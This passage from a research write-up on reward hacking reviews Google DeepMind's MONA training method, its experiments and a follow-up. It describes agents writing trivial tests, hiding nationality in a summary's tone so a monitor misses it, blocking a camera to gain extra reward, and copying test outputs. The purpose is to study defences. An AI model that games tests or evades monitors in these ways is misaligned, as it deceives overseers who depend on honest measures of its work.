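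Tencent relied mainly on keeping exploitable tasks out of T1's training. A language model audited the tasks and rejected those with leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, or verifiers too weak to check the goal. But the verifier runs in the sandbox that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering during an attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest making the test files read-only and verifying their checksums.

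### MONA and the removal of long-range credit

These defences depend on someone anticipating or noticing the hack. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that doesn't, at least for hacks that take several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

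$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where s′ is the next state. The second term is what a critic estimates. MONA removes it and maximises

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

instead. The first part is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing what actually happens. In the example, the overseer would have to approve of searching for the test files on its merits. The later success of copying the outputs gives the search no credit.

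#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, for example because every test had the same answer. Its measured reward was higher than that of the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

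In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

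The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. The main experiment computed values exactly instead of learning them. The agent did the task as intended when it looked one step ahead and had a good approval signal. As it looked more steps ahead, it began to block the camera.

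The MONA experiments are the closest evidence on whether value estimates promote multi-step exploits. They show that training on accurate value estimates can produce a hack when credit extends far enough, but they don't compare a learned critic with critic-free training. In a version trained with PPO, the model hacked in 91.5% of attempts under ordinary training and in none under MONA. PPO normally includes a critic in both cases, so having one doesn't by itself cause hacking; what matters is how far ahead its predictions reach.

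#### What MONA costs

MONA gives up much of what a critic is supposed to add, because an agent can't learn from a delayed success unless the overseer recognised in advance that the action was promising. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder, and say that MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. By design, MONA also earns less measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

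MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. An agent that can already see the expected outputs can copy them in a single action, and only the reward for that action can discourage this. The overseer also has to judge every turn, so a batch of 512 attempts with 64 turns each requires almost 33,000 approvals. MONA's experiments with language models had just two steps per attempt, so its performance on long coding tasks is unknown.

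A critic that learns from final scores can't replace the overseer. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the resulting score as the approval, which is a Monte Carlo value estimate from a single continuation. The hack returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of the summary. A critic that accurately predicted the same scores would create the same incentive.

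*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from a different kind of learned model. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was exact. Heath attributes the low success rate to insufficient training: the run lasted 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes is unlikely to have learned to block a camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

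### Can value predictions help overseers?

An overseer reviewing an attempt with hundreds of tool calls could start where the predicted score changes most. In the example, the prediction rises from 0.31 to 0.44 when the agent finds the test files and then to 1.00 when it copies the outputs, so the largest jump occurs where it cheats. No experiment seems to have tested whether this helps people or monitoring software catch hacks.

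The accuracy tests give some reason for doubt, because ordinary critics often missed changes in the true value. A generative critic like Shan and colleagues' may do better, and its written analysis could help a reviewer. However, it is rewarded only for predicting the score, so its training doesn't encourage it to mention that a promising step is a cheat.

A reviewer also can't tell from a jump in the prediction why the score is likely to be higher. Finding the real cause of a bug might raise the prediction from 0.30 to 0.90, and the reviewer would have to read the transcript to tell this from a hack. The jumps also shrink as the agent hacks more consistently. If the agent searches for the test files 95% of the time and copies the outputs 95% of the time when it finds them, a perfect critic predicts 0.93 at the start, 0.97 after the search and 1.00 after the copying. The only warning is then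 a high initial prediction on a task that should be hard.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same limitation with a prediction market in which an overseer asks traders to forecast how well a loan summary will score. The traders may spot the hidden signal of nationality and correctly forecast a high score without telling the overseer that anything is wrong. The overseer then approves the summary and rewards the hack. A critic can also predict the score correctly without revealing the hack, because its training data contain no judgment of whether the conduct was acceptable. Heath's second classifier does predict misconduct, but it had to learn from examples already labelled as hacks.
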